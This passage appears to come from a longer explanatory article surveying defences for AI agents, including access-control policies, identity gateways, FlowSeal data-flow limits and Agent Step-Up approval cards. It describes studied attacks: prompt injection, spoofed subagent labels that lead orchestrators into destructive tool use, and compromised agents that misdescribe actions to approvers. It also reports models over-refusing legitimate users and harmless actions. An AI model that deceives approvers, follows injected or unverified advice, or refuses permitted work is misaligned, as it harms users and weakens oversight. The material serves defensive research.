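| No built-in signal of each token's level | 96.9% | 4.7% | 26.5% |

The last two versions used a simpler weighting. The final one has the best Tensor Trust score because it refused nearly everything. The Tensor Trust test used here contained only attacks, so a model that refused everyone, including legitimate users, would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure whether the trained models still accepted the right access code. The three-level version scored well on two tests but was no better than the untrained model at ignoring planted questions.

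Even standard training let through 124 of 1,346 attacks. An attacker who tried ten at random from the collection would have a better than 60% chance that at least one worked. Bolliger and Jäger did not test attacks adapted to their models, and they warn against using the method as the only safety layer.

### Rules written by a model and enforced by software

Another option is to have a model write the rules as code and a policy engine apply them, as *AutoCedar* also does. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, the one-step method got five policies for denying access wrong, out of only eight.

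The structured method splits each requirement into its parts: whether it allows or denies access, who is acting, the action, the resource, the conditions and the purpose. It compares these parts with a list of the organisation's terms. The model then writes the code, and ordinary software checks that the code runs, meets style rules and passes some tests. Two further checks test for missing conditions about ownership ("their own records") and status ("pending orders").

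| Result | One-step method | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements turned into correct policies | 57 of 372 | 187 of 372 |
| Correct policies where both methods produced one | 57 of 77 | 70 of 77 |
| Working prohibitions | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership conditions included | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status conditions included | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

In most of its failures, the one-step method produced no policy. The structured method also produced none for 166 of the 372 requirements, so people would have to write those policies. The paper states in one place that its safety checks reduced the security errors to zero, but its results include a faulty prohibition.

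A missing ownership condition would give access to too many people, as with the *AutoCedar* rule about band members, but an administrator can inspect the code before anyone uses it.

"Correct" here means that the code passed the automated checks. The tests came from the same breakdown of the requirement as the code, so if the model misread the requirement, both could contain the same mistake. The paper proposes generating the tests separately to reduce this risk.

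### Keeping identity outside the model

A correct policy is no use if the software applies it to the wrong person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an earlier system, aiAuthZ, that checks identity and permissions on a separate machine. Its gateway ties each message to an identity and checks every tool call against rules that the agent cannot read. Ash, the agent in the case where an impostor changed a display name, had no such gateway.

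Identity also matters when agents give work to one another. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested orchestrators, agents that divide a task among several subagents and decide whose advice to follow. In each of 1,890 tasks, one subagent had a harmful or careless goal and the other three served the user. The researchers could change the label that described a subagent's model without changing the model.

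In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with a tool that secretly deleted every cache folder. The orchestrator let a subagent run the tool because its label falsely placed it in the orchestrator's own model family. Another subagent checked the work only after the deletion.

Orchestrators acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average, even when another subagent contradicted it. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often they obtained that advice. When they had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

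Signed labels would prevent such swaps. But a signature proves only which agent gave the advice, and an attacker may have fed false information to a genuine agent. Signing could even increase the harm if an orchestrator trusted advice because the agent's name was verified. Of the three defences the researchers tried, hiding the identity labels helped most consistently. This suggests that software should use identities to set permissions, while the model evaluates the advice without seeing the labels.

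Bio-MemArt is a design that controls access to an agent's memory by matching the user's face or palm to an enrolled reference, so a persuasive message alone should not open it. The system would still be vulnerable to the usual biometric attacks, and a match would not show that the stored notes were true.

### Limits on where data may flow

An agent acting for the right person can still encounter harmful text. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL (2025) as a design that separates trusted control flow, the sequence of steps a program takes, from untrusted data. If only the user's request can determine those steps, an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a new one. The email might still supply a false value, such as an account number, so the software also needs rules about where each value may be used.

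*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, a system of such rules built to stop personal agents from revealing private records. The paper compares FlowSeal with instructions telling the agent to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked in three attacks.

| Attack | Consent instructions | FlowSeal |
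|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask the agent to delete false entries from a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Make the request by email and collect the answer in a shared document | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In the second attack, the list mixes real and invented facts about a person. The agent deletes the invented facts, so the remaining ones must be true. The consent instructions fail because the agent does not treat tidying a list as sharing information.

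FlowSeal does not depend on the agent to recognise this. It labels each private record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, separate software checks the destination, permitting those the owner has approved and blocking those the owner has banned. For an unknown destination, another language model compares the proposed text with the private records and answers only "safe" or "blocked". This model does not see the conversation, so an attacker cannot argue with it directly.

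The researchers prove that no private record can reach an unauthorised destination unless this last model makes a mistake. The protection therefore still depends on a language model's judgement, but for a much narrower task. When the researchers removed the software that intercepts the agent's actions, leakage in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 28.4%.

FlowSeal prevents secrets from leaking, whereas account recovery needs protection against false data. The bank could use a similar rule that lets the assistant repeat an email address from a chat but blocks login links from being sent to it. The study excluded prompt injection, so its results do not show how well FlowSeal would work if an attacker got the agent to include text that misled the checker.

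### Approval tied to one exact action

Some actions are safe only if the account holder wants them, so a fixed rule cannot settle every case. Many agents pause and ask for approval, but the person may see only the agent's description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval adds protection only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it, and if it covers exactly the action that the software then carries out. Similarly, European payment rules already require the code that approves a payment to be tied to the amount and the recipient.

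An audit of ten software systems for building and running agents checked whether an action could be changed after a person had approved it. It could in four of the eight systems where this was measurable. None of the seven systems tested for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could make in one run.

The proposed alternative, Agent Step-Up, builds an approval card from the action itself. In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent secretly copies an attacker. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but the card lists both recipients. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

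Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when they saw only the agent's description and 98% of the time when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless actions when they saw the card, but none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals of harmless actions were a side effect of the test, because the card showed that the "report" was only placeholder text. Without those cases, the models would have refused about 2% of harmless actions.

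The researchers also used simple programs to simulate human approvers. When the agent lied about its actions, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% if the approver saw the card and compared it with the original task. The card included the agent's explanation, and it made no difference for an approver who believed that explanation. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate for this approver to 5%.

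Using a separate phone to approve actions brought no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. However, the simulated attackers never took over the computer's display, so a phone might still protect against attackers who do. Flooding the approver with requests was harder to stop. Even with limits on their number, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver who sometimes missed details. No people took part, so the tests did not measure how often real users would notice an attack.

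### An account recovery request step by step

In the Instagram takeovers, attackers asked an assistant to send a reset link to a new address, and nothing compared that address with the one on file. Suppose that an impostor tries the same thing at Ana's bank, and that the bank uses a gateway like Agent Step-Up:

1. The impostor claims to be Ana and asks for a login link at a new address. The assistant believes the claim and proposes a tool call containing Ana's account, the action and the address.
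2. The gateway, which runs on a separate machine, receives the call. It compares the address with the enrolled one and finds that they differ, so the bank's policy requires Ana's approval.
3. The gateway stores the call, computes a hash of it, and gives the assistant only a reference number.
4. Ana's enrolled phone displays a card from the gateway, which states that somebody wants to send a login link for her account to an address not on file.
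5. If Ana approves, her phone signs a value computed from the hash, the reference number and a fresh nonce.
6. The gateway checks the signature with Ana's public key and carries out the stored call once. If the assistant comes back with a different address, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

The impostor fails at step 5 because Ana did not ask for a link and has no reason to approve one. The assistant still accepts the false claim, but the only result is an unwanted message on her phone. Ana could approve the link by mistake, especially if the impostor phoned her and pretended to work for the bank.

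Kodathala and colleagues used a mathematical model to prove that the software can carry out only an action the user approved. The proof assumes that the user reads the card and ignores the agent's explanation, that the page displaying the card is trustworthy, and that only the rightful owner can register the first key.

The last assumption matters if Ana really has lost her phone and needs to register a new key. Agent Step-Up requires a one-time token, delivered outside the agent, before anyone can register a first key. The bank could use a similar token for replacement keys, but would have to either send it to something Ana had enrolled earlier or give it to her after checking her identity in person.

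### Revoking delegated permission

The system must also be able to revoke permissions. Suppose the bank lets agent A export customer data, and A passes this permission to agent B. If the bank later revokes A's permission, B should lose it too, unless the bank also gave B permission directly. Someone who knows only that A and B could both export data before the revocation can't tell whether B should keep its permission.

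Choi and colleagues calculate how much a system must remember to handle such cases correctly. With N agents and one type of permission, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories can give the same access now but require different decisions after some future revocation. For ten agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Telling them apart takes only 45 bits, a trivial amount for a database, but a short summary in an agent's memory can easily omit a detail that matters later.

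One test used pairs of histories in which the same revocation required opposite answers. Four openly available models, given short extracts of the recorded events, got both answers right in zero to two of 16 pairs. When software also supplied the correct current decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. This mostly shows that the models could repeat a decision they had been given, so the software might as well enforce it directly. Models also sometimes answered wrongly from notes that contained the necessary information, so better notes alone would not be enough.

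Permissions are also awkward to revoke in the role-aware models. A policy engine can stop granting a permission as soon as an administrator deletes it, but a permission learned in training stays in the weights until somebody retrains the model.

### The cost in flexibility

Stricter systems also block some legitimate actions. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks that required no private information, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. In another test, the agent was supposed to share records after getting consent from their owner, who would agree if asked. Only 32.7% of the records reached the person who needed them with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the weaker defences. This was partly because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

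A system can reduce the number of approvals by letting users approve a class of similar actions at once. In Agent Step-Up, such an approval can allow any amount up to a limit, but only for a fixed recipient. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. Compared with approving each action separately, approving a class lowered the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver usually read the card, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading.

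How strict the checks should be depends on the action. If the bank's assistant wrongly refuses to explain a fee, Ana can rephrase the question or call the bank. A wrong refusal during account recovery could lock her out of her money for days, so a bank that adopts strict checks also needs enough staff to help customers who fail them.
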